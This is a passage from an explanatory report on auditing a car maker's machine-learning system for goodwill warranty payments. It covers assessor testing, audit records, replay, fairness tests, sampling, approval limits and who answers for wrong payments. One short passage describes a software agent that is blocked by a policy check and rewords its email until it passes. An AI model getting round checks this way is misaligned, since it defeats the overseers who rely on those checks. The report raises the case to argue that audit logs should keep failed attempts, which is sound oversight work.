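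### Test cases with known errors

The company can also test the assessors with the mixture of sound and deliberately wrong recommendations suggested earlier for testing explanations. It slips these files into their normal work and counts both the wrong recommendations they catch and the sound ones they reject, since an assessor who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It also has to stop any payments on the test files before they reach a dealer.

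A few test cases are too few to measure precisely how often one assessor catches the model's mistakes. If she catches five out of 20, her true rate could be from about 9% to 49%. If 16 assessors together catch 80 out of 320, the group's rate is probably between 20% and 30%, which is precise enough for the company to judge whether its human review works.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including known-wrong cases in reviewers' training. This seems especially useful for goodwill, because assessors rarely find out that a real payment was wrong, but can learn of a mistake on a test case the same day. However, practice alone may not be enough. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine by researchers who want the EU to require tests of human oversight, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.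 Test cases also cover only the mistakes that someone at the company has already thought of.

### Reasons and time

The reasons assessors give for overrides can distinguish kinds of disagreement that the override rate counts together. An assessor may write that the dealer's video shows a manufacturing flaw, that the guideline is too strict for this engine, or that 60% feels fairer. A colleague can check the first reason. The second is a complaint about policy that the business specialists should hear, and the third gives an auditor almost nothing to examine. The lending studies suggest that overrides of the first kind are the most likely to help. De-Arteaga and her colleagues also cite research showing that people are less prone to automation bias when they must answer to others for their decisions.

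Each reason for an override can sound sensible while the overall pattern is unfair. Lee, Alvero and their colleagues describe a reform in Kentucky that gave judges a recommended default for bail. Judges overrode it to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. A company should also compare overrides across dealers, vehicle series and customer groups. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its experiment, suggests showing decision-makers such data about their own decisions.

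A limit on cases per hour addresses a different problem, time pressure. Studies cited by De-Arteaga and her colleagues found that time pressure and complex tasks can make people rely too much on a system. None of the experiments described here tests a limit directly. If an unclear request takes 20 minutes, as in the earlier example, a limit of three per hour would at least remove the reward for rushing. It cannot make anyone read the file, so the company should also check whether assessors open the attachments and whether they decide too quickly to have viewed them, such as by accepting a recommendation after 40 seconds when the file includes a two-minute video.

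The limit also has to still work after the software changes. In Yorke's experiment, one rule for sending uncertain answers to a person flagged 0.9% of them in one version of the system and 41% in another. If each flagged request took 20 minutes to review, 10,000 requests would require 30 hours of work with the first version and almost 1,370 with the second. The gap came partly from how the system extracted its confidence scores, and BMW's model would probably vary much less. Still, a company that updates its model without checking how many requests the new version flags may leave reviewers with far too little time.

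### Approvals as well as refusals

Companies tend to find the mistakes that somebody complains about. A customer who receives nothing may protest through her dealer, but one who receives 100% instead of 50% will not. Reviewing only complaints would therefore miss overpayments. Auditors who save money by checking only large payments would miss underpayments instead.

When a bank refuses a good loan, the mistake usually leaves no trace, as Costello and colleagues point out, whereas a bad loan it approves eventually shows up as a default. The call workers in Allegheny County caught mistakes in one direction more easily than the other, so a company cannot assume that reviewers who are good at catching wrong refusals are also good at catching wrong payments.

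Reviewing only the payments that look generous also makes the policy stricter in practice. Suppose 50 payments are too high and 50 are too low by the same amount, so the errors cancel out in the budget. If reviewers correct half of the excessive payments, 25 will still be too high and 50 too low. There are a quarter fewer mistakes, but customers as a group now receive less than the company's guidelines would give them. Assessors who notice that reviewers question only generous payments will probably become stricter as well.

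The number of complaints is a poor guide to the number of wrong refusals. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may not object because they do not know how to, or because they fear that objecting will count against them. A dealer who depends on BMW for future payments might have that fear, and a customer who has never heard of goodwill will not know there was anything to object to. Reviewers therefore need a random sample of refusals, partial payments and full payments, including those nobody has questioned.

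## What must be recorded and tested for an audit?

Rereading a random sample of refusals and payments is useful only if the reader can find out what happened in each case and has something to compare it with. What she needs depends on whether she is auditing one payment, the model, or the process around it:

| Audit of | Standard | Evidence | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One payment | Rules, guidelines and approval limits in force that day | The record of the payment | Complied, broke a rule, or cannot be decided |
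| The model | Requirements the company set before testing, such as a limit on unequal treatment | Test results for one version | Met, not met, or too little data to tell |
| The process | The company's own controls and any auditing standard it has adopted | Change approvals, access rights, samples of records and reviews | Controls worked during the period, or had stated weaknesses |

A good result in one audit does not guarantee a good result in the others. A payment can comply with every guideline even if nobody approved the model that recommended it, and a carefully managed process can still produce a model that favours owners of expensive cars.

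None of these verdicts shows that 50% was the right amount. If a guideline allows anything from 30% to 70%, every figure in that range passes. An auditor can still determine whether the assessor was allowed to pay 50%, which facts she had, and whether she gave a reason that a colleague can check.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise account of what an audit verdict needs. It divides a verdict into five parts: the action, the context in which it happened, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence from tampering. If any part is missing, the verdict is incomplete or hard to trust. This is a position paper about software agents, which are language models that take actions such as sending emails or making payments, but an auditor of goodwill payments has to establish the same five things.

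### The record of one payment

For each payment or refusal, the company should keep the following:

| Field | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Facts as the model and the assessor saw them, including the dealer's comment and attachments | Whether they had correct and complete information |
| Versions of the model, rules and guidelines | Which policy applied |
| Cost settings | Whether the model favoured customers or the manufacturer |
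| Uncertainty, and the limit for automation | Whether the model was allowed to settle the request |
| Recommendation before and after rounding and capping | Whether a figure came from the model or from a fixed rule |
| Explanation shown, with its reference group | What the assessor knew about the recommendation |
| Assessor's decision and reason, and her first figure if she gave one | Whether she judged the case, and on what grounds |
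| Approval limit and approver | Whether someone with authority agreed to the payment |
| Time of each step | Which versions were in force, and in what order things happened |

The record must document each step from prediction to payment separately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and sets out minimum fields for each. In a goodwill request, the model might predict 47.3%, the software might recommend 50%, the assessor might decide on 60%, and the accounts department might transfer the wrong sum. A single field containing "60%" would record only the assessor's decision.

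*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes a similar record for decisions such as loans. Its software puts the inputs, the prediction, the reasons for it, the time and the versions of the model and policy into one digitally signed packet. The packet has no field for a person's decision, so a car maker using the model for decision support would have to add the assessor's decision.

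### One disputed payment

In an invented example, a national sales company decides that from 1 March it will pay at most 50% for cars with more than 120,000 km. On 2 March an assessor opens a request for parts costing €903.30. The file gives a mileage of 121,500 km. The model, which nobody has retrained since the change, recommends 70%. She pays 50% and writes "new mileage limit" as her reason. The customer hears that a neighbour with a similar car received 70% in February, and complains about the €180.66 difference.

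An auditor with the full record can settle this in minutes. The payment complied because the assessor applied the right guideline to the facts she had. The auditor should also report a fault in the model, because its recommendation did not comply and other assessors may have accepted similar ones.

Each missing field would cause a different problem:

| Missing field | What the auditor can no longer tell |
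|---|---|
| Time of the decision | Whether the new limit applied |
| Recommendation | That the assessor overrode the model, and that the model was out of date |
| Model version | Which other payments the same fault may have affected |
| Assessor's reason | Whether she applied the guideline or happened to choose 50% |
| Mileage as she saw it | Whether she made a mistake or relied on someone else's |

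The mileage is the easiest field to get wrong, because the company may think its database already holds it. Suppose the dealer corrects a typing error in April, changing the mileage in the database to 119,500 km. An auditor who looks up the car in May might conclude that the assessor invented a reason to pay less. A copy of the data recorded on 2 March would show that she acted correctly on a wrong figure. The company should reconsider the payment, but it has no grounds for reprimanding her.

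If the time is missing, the right verdict is that nobody can decide whether the payment complied. Nian and colleagues prove a simple but important point about such cases: if a rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, the auditor cannot apply the rule, however much else the system has logged. It is therefore better to start from the written rules and list the fields each one needs than to start from whatever data the software happens to produce. If a company has 20 rules and three of them depend on who approved the payment, a record without the approver leaves only 17, or 85%, that anyone can check. (This applies to rules that a machine could check. A rule that a payment must be "proportional" still needs judgement when every field is present.)

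The record should also include failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, changes the text and succeeds on the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the second email cannot tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or got around the check. Similarly, a dealer who resubmits a refused request with a different defect code may be correcting a mistake or getting around the refusal. If the software overwrites the first request, the auditor sees an ordinary approval.

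### Protecting the record

An audit is of little use if someone can edit the evidence without being noticed. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second level, users can add entries but not delete or reorder them. At the third level, each entry also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone changes an old payment from 50% to 70%, the codes no longer match. At the highest level, the company also signs the entries digitally, so an outsider can verify them without relying on the company's system.

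An administrator who controls the whole chain could make a change and then recalculate all the codes. The company can prevent this by regularly giving the latest code to someone outside the department, such as its external auditor. However, a signature doesn't show that an entry is true, so if a dealer enters a false defect code, the signed record will still contain it.

Records can be well protected with little delay. Nian and colleagues describe software that checked each of an agent's actions and wrote a signed, linked record, with a typical delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Privacy is a more serious constraint than speed, because dealers' comments and videos may contain personal data that the company cannot keep indefinitely.

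### What developers log

Developers often record things that help them build a model rather than things that would help someone audit it. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, studied 85 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. All the projects used tools for privacy, explanation, fairness or security, so their developers had at least thought about such matters. The researchers classified a sample of 340 logging statements, the lines of code that write to a log:

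| What the statement recorded | Share |
|---|---|
| No metric, mostly debugging messages and general information | 73.2% |
| Training settings | 14.1% |
| Performance, such as accuracy | 5.0% |
| The model's learned weights | 4.4% |
| Unclear | 3.2% |

Some developers calculated fairness measures without logging them, but the evidence is not necessarily lost. In one credit project, the developers saved the results in a separate file. This may be enough for an auditor if the company keeps the file and links it to the right model version.

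In a survey by the same researchers, 21 of 22 practitioners agreed that logging fairness measures was vital for auditing, but none reported recording measures of individual fairness. These measures show whether a model treats similar people alike, which is what the customer with the luckier neighbour wants to know. Only 0.8% of the people invited replied, and most respondents were researchers. The projects were also public code rather than companies' payment systems, which may keep much better records of who paid what.

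### Replaying decisions

Replaying means running a stored request through the stored version of the model to see whether it gives the same recommendation. BMW's published model adds up the outputs of fixed decision trees, so the result should match exactly. If it does not, someone may have changed the inputs, recorded the wrong version or altered the recommendation afterwards. To replay a request, the company has to keep the trees, the scale it used for mileage and costs, the formula that assigned defect codes to columns, and the rules for rounding and capping.

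The same test can show what a new version would change before the company introduces it. Suppose a company replays 10,000 requests and the new model gives the same recommendation in 96% of them. In the other 400, it recommends ten percentage points less in 350 cases and ten more in 50. If every bill were €2,053.12, as in the earlier example, customers and dealers would receive about €62,000 less in total. A manager who saw only the 96% figure might approve the update as routine.

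A replay tests only the software. To find out whether an assessor's decision was unusual, an auditor can give the same file to several of her colleagues without showing them the model's recommendation or the original payment. This is a small version of the noise audits described earlier, and it is easy to read too much into the result. Suppose five colleagues choose figures from 40% to 60% and the original assessor paid 30%. If all six judge such files in the same way and no two figures are equal, the original is equally likely to hold any of the six ranks, from lowest to highest. It will therefore fall outside the range of the other five one time in three by chance. With 19 colleagues, this would happen one time in ten.

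The comparison is therefore a good reason to ask the assessor for an explanation, but it is not enough to judge her by. If her colleagues' percentages range from 0% to 100%, the auditor learns more about the guideline than about her.

### Testing for unequal treatment

An auditor can look for unequal treatment without knowing what any customer deserves. She copies a real request, changes one attribute, such as the vehicle series, and runs both versions through the model. She repeats this for 1,000 requests and averages the differences. If the version with the more expensive series receives six points more on average, the series alone accounts for the difference.

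A car's attributes depend on one another, which makes them hard to test separately. A test that changes only the series will miss any preference that operates through parts costs. If the auditor also changes the costs, the files differ in more than one attribute, and the gap between their recommendations may partly reflect a sensible policy on large bills. The auditor should run both tests, report both results, and discard impossible combinations, such as an electric car with a defect code for a fuel pump.

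An auditor can compare markets more easily when each has its own model, because she can run the same file through both. BMW lets markets follow different strategies, but if both markets' guidelines suggest 50% for that file and one model recommends 35%, the strategies do not explain the gap. If the model uses customer type, she can test for differences between private and business customers by switching it.

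A protected trait such as nationality is harder to test if the model does not have it as an input, because there is nothing to switch. The model may still use a stand-in, such as the location of the dealer. Suppose that switching the location to certain districts lowers the recommendation by six points. If 60% of one group of customers use dealers there, compared with 20% of everyone else, that group receives on average

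(0.60 − 0.20) × 6 = 2.4 points less

because of the location. The paired files supply the six points, but the auditor has to get the two percentages from somewhere else, and the company may not know its customers' nationality.

She could simply compare the average payments of the two groups, but one group might drive older cars. Kareem and Çeliktaş try to separate acceptable reasons from unacceptable ones. Before using the model, the company draws a diagram of how each fact influences the others and marks the routes by which a trait may affect the decision. The auditor then calculates:

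harm rate = share of cases in which changing the trait changes the decision, counting only forbidden routes

Kareem and Çeliktaş tested the method mainly on 10,000 artificial loan applicants. When gender affected decisions only through permitted facts, the model approved 32.1% of men and 25.5% of women, and the harm rate was zero. When they added direct discrimination against women, the harm rate rose to 43%.

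However, leaving the direct route out of the diagram lowered the measured harm rate to 1.2%, although the model still discriminated. The company draws the diagram, so it could miss discrimination by mistake or choose a flattering version. The paper's test of a stand-in is also hard to interpret, because it uses a penalty for applicants over 55 as a stand-in for gender, but age does not depend on gender in the published equations. For goodwill, the most useful part of the proposal may be that the company commits in advance. If it must write down beforehand that the price of a car may affect the payment but the dealer's district may not, it cannot make up a justification after an auditor finds a gap.

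Testing assessors takes more work than testing the model, because an assessor who receives both versions of a file will notice. For each file, the auditor can instead split the assessors randomly in half and give each half a different version. If contributions have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, she would need about 565 judgements of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of five points. With 16 assessors, that is about 71 files each. Testing only the model would take much less work, but it would miss any unequal treatment that assessors add when they override its recommendations.

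### Watching for drift

A model that passes its tests may be out of date within months. The company can use the random sample of automated requests that assessors judge independently to detect this, if it decides beforehand which results will count as a warning.

Suppose assessors judge 200 automated requests a month without seeing the model's figure, and they normally disagree with it on 2%. The company expects four disagreements and investigates when there are nine or more. Chance alone would trigger an investigation in about one month out of 50. If a budget cut raised the disagreement rate to 6%, the company would have an 85% chance of noticing in the first full month. At five minutes per clear request, the sample takes about 17 hours of assessors' time.

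The company should also monitor the inputs, such as the share of requests for electric cars or the average percentage that dealers ask for. These figures take very little effort to collect. They can reveal a new kind of car or a new habit among dealers, but not a change of policy, so they cannot replace the sample.

### How many payments to check

If an auditor checks a random sample of automated payments and finds no errors, the true error rate may still be above zero. The highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean sample of n payments is the rate p at which such a result would occur only 5% of the time:

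(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For samples of this size, p is roughly 3/n. The number of errors that could remain among 7,000 automated payments is surprisingly large:

| Payments checked, no errors found | 95% upper bound | Possible errors in 7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 340 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 140 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 70 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 35 |

An auditor who finds no errors in a sample of 150 still cannot rule out 140 errors overall, although this does not mean that there probably are that many. If she finds one error in the sample, the upper bound rises to about 3.1%, or almost 220 errors.

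She has to define an error before she starts. A payment that breaks a written limit or relies on the wrong mileage clearly counts, but one that she would have made slightly larger does not. She also needs a rule for incomplete records. If ten of the 150 files lack the field she needs and she finds no errors in the other 140, reporting a clean sample of 150 would be misleading. If the same share of all the files is incomplete, she would be unable to judge roughly 470 of the 7,000 payments.

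A simple random sample can miss small groups completely. If 1% of automated requests involve electric cars, a sample of 150 requests has a 22% chance of containing none of them. An auditor who is worried about these requests should sample them separately.

Financial auditors often give larger payments a greater chance of selection because mistakes in them cost more. If they weight goodwill cases by the amount paid, a refusal has a weight of zero and is never sampled, even if the customer asked for €5,000. Weighting by the amount requested allows refusals to be sampled and still directs most of the effort to expensive cases.

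### What a language model makes harder

If the company uses a language model to read dealers' comments, replaying a decision may no longer give the same result. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on all the earlier ones. Software usually picks tokens partly at random, so a different choice near the beginning can change everything after it. If each of 100 choices has a 98% chance of matching the previous run, the two texts have about a 13% chance of being identical.

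To reproduce a recommendation, a company has to keep the exact model, its instructions, the software and the settings for random choice. Running the model on its own premises helps, because an outside provider may update or withdraw it. Mo and colleagues ran their warranty model this way and write that this makes its outputs fully reproducible. But even with all of these records, tiny rounding differences between computers can change a close decision.

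The safest approach is to store the language model's original output together with the passage it relied on. An auditor can then check whether the comment says that the owner complained of the same noise under warranty, without having to reproduce the output.

Replaying is still a useful test of stability. She could run the same comment 20 times and count how often the extracted facts change. If the model finds the earlier complaint in 12 runs and misses it in 8, and the complaint adds 30 percentage points to the recommendation, then who pays €271 of the €903.30 for parts depends on chance. A company could send comments with inconsistent results to an assessor.

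When a language model can search databases or call other programs, there are more steps to record, including retries and handovers between programs. Reconstructing these steps later is a poor substitute for recording them. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so that an auditor can identify which agent wrote it without logs. The method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent in the main tests, but only 22% to 24% after the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers. Even perfect attribution would not show whether a payment complied with a guideline.

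### Approval limits and separation of duties

The process audit can use controls that companies have long applied to ordinary spending, such as an approval limit, which is the largest amount someone may approve alone. An assessor might be allowed to approve up to €2,000 and need a manager's agreement above that. A dealer could get around the limit by splitting a €3,000 repair into two requests of €1,500, so the software should add up requests for the same car before it applies the limit.

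A model can have an approval limit too. If it may pay up to €1,000 without an assessor's approval, no single mistake can cost the company more than that. But a fault can repeat thousands of times before anyone notices, and 7,000 payments of €1,000 come to €7 million. A limit on the daily total would stop such a fault much sooner.

Separation of duties means that no one person controls every step of a payment. For example, the assessor who approves a contribution should not be able to change the dealer's bank details. The same principle applies to whoever sets a model's policy. In the market A test described earlier, a different cost matrix produced 70 more full payments in 1,462 requests, or about 480 in 10,000. If each of these went from 50% to 100% on parts costing €903.30, the company would pay about €216,000 more per 10,000 requests. A developer could make this change by editing a few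 numbers in a table, so the company should require approval from someone with the authority to spend that amount. A second person should test the new version before release.

These controls mainly prevent the company from paying too much. A refusal never exceeds an approval limit, so a model that wrongly refused every request for a certain engine could pass every control. To protect customers as well, the company could require a second review of refusals when the requested amount is high, and require the same approval for a stricter cost matrix as for a more generous one.

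### Published standards

German public auditors have a standard for AI systems, IDW PS 861, from their professional institute, the Institut der Wirtschaftsprüfer. The German trade journal Betriebs-Berater (2023) announced it in April, explaining that AI systems are typically one-offs, shaped by how people create, train and use them. That description fits goodwill systems, because two markets can use the same algorithm and end up with different policies.

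According to Rödl & Partner's *AI in Business* (2025), the standard divides an AI system into governance, compliance and monitoring; data; algorithms and models; the application; and the IT infrastructure. The company needs to document responsibilities, check the origin and quality of its data, and have a procedure for testing and approving manual changes to the model. It should deploy only authorised and verified versions, and the system should clearly signal when a person has to step in. In June 2025, the firm still cited the March 2023 version of the standard. It sells audits under this standard, so it has a commercial interest in promoting them.

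ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. An independent body can certify that a company meets the standard. The certificate is evidence about the company's management process, so a customer disputing a payment would learn little from it.

Internal auditors, who work for the company they examine, have guidance from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), their international professional body. The IIA (2024) updated its Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework in September 2024, expanding its coverage of language models and board oversight. The framework covers AI strategy, risks, and controls over data, algorithms and cybersecurity, and includes a checklist for auditors to adapt to their organisation. Its goal is "reasonable assurance", which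 auditors use to mean a high but not absolute level of confidence. The IIA's *AI Framework Support Tools* add questionnaires for the board, the audit committee and risk managers. An audit committee can use its questionnaire to check whether the internal audit plan covers AI.

An auditor applying a general standard can look for an approved policy and evidence that people follow it. The manufacturer has to set the figures that the standard doesn't include, such as the mileage limit, the acceptable gap between vehicle series and the number of errors to tolerate in 7,000 payments. Without these figures, set before the audit, the auditor has no basis for calling a payment wrong, even if the process is well documented.

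## Who answers for a wrong payment?

An auditor may find that a refusal broke the company's guideline and still not know who should answer for it, because several people shaped the refusal and each can point to someone else. The dealer can say that BMW decided, the assessor that she followed the recommendation, and the developer that the model only copies assessors.

### The actor and the forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relation between an actor, who has to explain a decision, and a forum, which can question and judge it. The actor may face consequences, which can be informal, such as bad publicity. Bovens wrote about public bodies in the European Union, but his terms fit a car maker just as well.

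An assessor is clearly accountable to her supervisor, but BMW is usually not accountable to a customer it refuses. The dealer may pass on a list of reasons, but nobody has to answer questions about it, so the list provides only transparency, which Bovens distinguishes from accountability. The customer can write to BMW, but unless a law requires it, BMW does not have to justify withholding money it never owed her. She can buy another brand next time, which is a real consequence for BMW, but the company may never learn why she left.

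The forum does not need the power to punish. Many ombudsmen cannot impose penalties, yet Bovens thinks they can be very effective at securing redress. Similarly, an internal auditor cannot discipline an assessor but reports to people who can.

An actor may also have to answer to too many forums, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Suppose an assessor pays 70% where the guideline suggests 50%, because the dealer has sent a convincing video. The dealer thinks the assessor did well, the budget manager thinks she overspent, and the auditor asks why she left the reason field empty. Each applies a different standard, and if the company does not say which comes first, the assessor will probably try to please whoever can hurt her most.

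### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly answer for what a learning machine does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between suitable alternatives. Under this principle, the operator of an ordinary machine is responsible as long as it behaves as the manual describes, because she knows what it will do. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

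A machine that learns may do something that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory. The building's operators did not choose those settings either. Matthias concludes that we must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover some of the harm they cause.

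The argument fits the lift better than it fits BMW's published model. The lift learns during use, while the goodwill model learns from past records and then stays fixed until someone retrains it, so the company can test it on thousands of old requests before it affects any customer. Matthias would answer that such tests yield only statistics. A developer who knows that the model agrees with assessors on 98% of the requests it settles cannot tell which customers will be in the other 2%, but she knows there will be some. Whoever decided that 2% was acceptable can explain the decision without having foreseen any particular refusal.

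Another of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its programmers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also makes it raise more false alarms. Matthias thinks they cannot justly be blamed for a false alarm, since they moved the errors to where they do less damage. The cost matrix of a goodwill model also trades one kind of error for another. But while there is a medical reason to prefer false alarms, a car maker has no comparable reason to favour either itself or its customers. The company made that choice freely, so by Matthias's principle it should answer for it.

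He also considers having a human expert check every result and take responsibility for it. He rejects this for the cancer program because the program exists for places without experts, and adds that nobody would need the machines if every one could have an expert beside it. BMW does have assessors and could have them check every recommendation properly, but each check reduces the saving that made the model attractive, so any remaining gap depends partly on what the company is willing to pay for.

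Other philosophers deny that the gap exists. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues against the assumption that technology creates one. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that too many people are responsible rather than too few. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should punish the driver, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an explanation and an assurance that he took care.

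Kiener proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she did nothing wrong. When a self-driving vehicle kills someone, its engineers, testers, regulators, users and safety consultants can therefore all be answerable. Each may be fully responsible without being solely responsible, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others are responsible too.

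This seems to fit goodwill better than a search for someone to blame. A developer may have had good reasons to leave dealers' comments out of the model, and a customer whose comment nobody read can still reasonably ask what they were. Kiener's second condition is less clearly met. A driver has an obligation to everyone on the road, but BMW has no general obligation to protect customers from paying for their own repairs. The obligation has to come from the company's guidelines, and assessors and developers owe it first to the company. If no guideline covers the customer's situation, perhaps nobody had an obligation to guard against her claim being refused.

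Kiener accepts that having so many answerable people creates practical difficulties. If five people can each explain only part of a refusal, the customer may have to write to all five, and each has an excuse to refer her to the next. A company can prevent this by naming one person to collect the explanations and reply.

Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that a responsibility gap is sometimes welcome. The newcomers at the German bank were glad that the loan system made decisions they would otherwise have had to answer for, but their relief didn't help the customers they refused. A goodwill payment is also hardly a tragic choice, since the company can reopen the file and pay.

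### When the nearest person takes the blame

In practice, people usually do find someone to blame, but it may be the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system at the person's expense.

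One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and the reactor was losing cooling water, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

Elish argues that other people had made the operators' mistake likely, though she does not claim that the operators did everything right. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had known for weeks about a pipe that kept clogging and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Two days earlier, a worker had left a valve closed after a routine test when it should have been open, and no indicator in the control room showed this.

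An assessor could easily end up in the same position. Suppose her screen shows a recommendation of 0% with a plausible explanation, but does not mention that the model cannot read the dealer's comment. She has a target of six requests an hour and accepts the recommendation. When the customer complains, the log shows the assessor's name, the time and her click. It does not record the meeting two years earlier where managers decided to leave comments out of the model, or who set the target. An investigator who relies on the log will therefore find the assessor first and may not look any further.

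Elish chose famous accidents to illustrate a pattern, so her work shows that the pattern can occur but not how often. Unlike a nuclear accident, a wrongly refused goodwill payment does not make headlines. The assessor is more likely to be blamed in a poor appraisal, which may be even harder to contest because no commission investigates what went wrong.

### One refusal, five possible causes

In an invented example, a customer's gearbox starts to rattle while her car is under warranty. The dealer finds nothing wrong. A year after the warranty ends, the gearbox fails, and the dealer asks the manufacturer to pay €903.30 for parts. The manufacturer's worldwide strategy is to pay for faults that the customer first reported under warranty. The model nevertheless recommends 0%, the assessor accepts, and the customer gets nothing. By the company's own standard, the refusal is unjustified, and it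 could have at least five causes:

| Cause | What an investigator would find | Who could have prevented it | Who answers to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment policy | The national guideline omits the exception for faults reported under warranty | The business specialists who wrote the guideline | The specialists to headquarters |
| Cost matrix | The same model trained with equal costs would have recommended a payment | The manager who approved the matrix | The manager to whoever sets goodwill strategy and budget |
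| Training data | The records contain no dealers' comments, so the model never learned that an earlier complaint matters | The developers, and the manager who released the model | The developers to that manager, and the manager to the business specialists |
| Dealer's entry | The dealer chose the wrong defect code or did not mention the earlier visit | The dealer | The dealer to the manufacturer and the customer |
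| Assessor's acceptance | The invoice from the earlier visit was in the file, and she did not open it | The assessor, if she had the time and authority | The assessor to her supervisor |

If the guideline is wrong, the model and the assessor may both have applied it correctly. The assessor could have pointed out that it made no sense for this customer, and a good company would want her to, but the people who wrote the guideline had much more control over the result.

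A developer who enters numbers in the cost matrix that a manager has approved is carrying out a policy, but one who changes them on his own initiative is setting policy without authority and should answer for it himself. In that case, the manager also has to explain why one person was able to make the change.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when the cause is the training data. The records contain hundreds of small decisions by assessors, some of whom have retired and none of whom knew that a model would learn from their work. They fit Bovens's description of the conduct of organisations as a product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Looking for the assessor who first refused to pay for a gearbox would be pointless. However, the developers and the manager recently decided to train on these records and release the result, and they can explain why they considered the records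 good enough.

The dealer is the only one of the five outside the company. If he left out the earlier visit, the model's answer and the assessor's were both reasonable given the facts available. The manufacturer can ask him to explain and can reject his future claims. The customer can complain to him directly, but she may not know that she should, since he also told her that BMW refused.

The customer should be able to get an answer from the manufacturer, whatever caused the wrong payment. Bovens calls this corporate accountability, in which the forum holds the organisation to account and does not have to work out which employee did what. The customer has no access to the cost matrix or the log, so if she had to identify the cause herself, she would in effect get no answer. The manufacturer can hold the responsible person to account afterwards.

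### When two causes overlap

An investigator might test the causes by correcting one at a time and seeing whether the recommendation changes. This can fail badly. Suppose that the dealer entered the wrong defect code and that the company also used a manufacturer-oriented cost matrix:

| | Wrong defect code | Right defect code |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer-oriented matrix | 0% | 0% |
| Equal costs | 0% | 50% |

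The actual case is in the top left cell. Correcting only the code or changing only the matrix still gives 0%. The investigator would conclude that neither made any difference, although the customer would have received €451.65 if both had been corrected.

*FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that avoids this mistake. A cause counts as responsible if changing it would alter the outcome once other changes, which do not alter the outcome by themselves, have been made. Here, the investigator first corrects the defect code, which leaves the refusal in place, and then changes the matrix, which turns the refusal into a payment. The matrix is therefore responsible, and the same test in the opposite order shows that the defect code is too. The rule assigns a cause a greater share of responsibility when fewer other changes have to be made first.

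Li and colleagues applied the rule to film and product recommendation systems that each combined suggestions from nine sources. They asked why an item did or did not appear in a user's top ten. Switching off one component at a time found at most 7.45% of the cases in which a component was responsible. A goodwill model has fewer overlapping parts, so one-at-a-time tests would probably miss less, but the example shows that they can miss a cause even when there are only two parts.

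With this method, a car maker can change a defect code in seconds, but to test the cost matrix it needs a second model trained on the same records with equal costs. Training and keeping one for each release would be sensible. Li and colleagues stress that their method does not establish intent or liability. It can show that the matrix contributed to the refusal, but not whether the manager who approved the matrix understood what it would do.

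Kiener illustrates the moral side of such cases with two assassins who shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither can excuse himself by pointing to the other. Similarly, the dealer cannot defend a careless entry by saying that the matrix would have led to a refusal anyway, nor can the manager defend the matrix by pointing to the dealer.

Finding both causes also matters for other customers. Correcting only the defect code would still leave this customer with nothing, and if the company pays her as an exception without changing the matrix, it will go on refusing similar requests from people who never complain.

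### Signing off and being in control

A company can assign responsibility for a payment to the person who signed it off or to the person who controlled it. Going by the signature is simple because everyone knows in advance whose name is on the decision. It also gives the signer a reason to check the payment, and makes it hard for them to claim afterwards that somebody else was in charge.

Holding the person who signs responsible is a problem when she has too little control over the decision. Suppose an assessor receives 40 unclear requests in an eight-hour day and needs 20 minutes to judge each one properly. She has time for 24. If she signs all 40, she alone, not the manager who assigned them, is formally responsible for the 16 she had no time to judge properly. If responsibility followed actual control, the manager would answer for the lack of time on those 16, unless the assessor could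 have sent them back unsigned.

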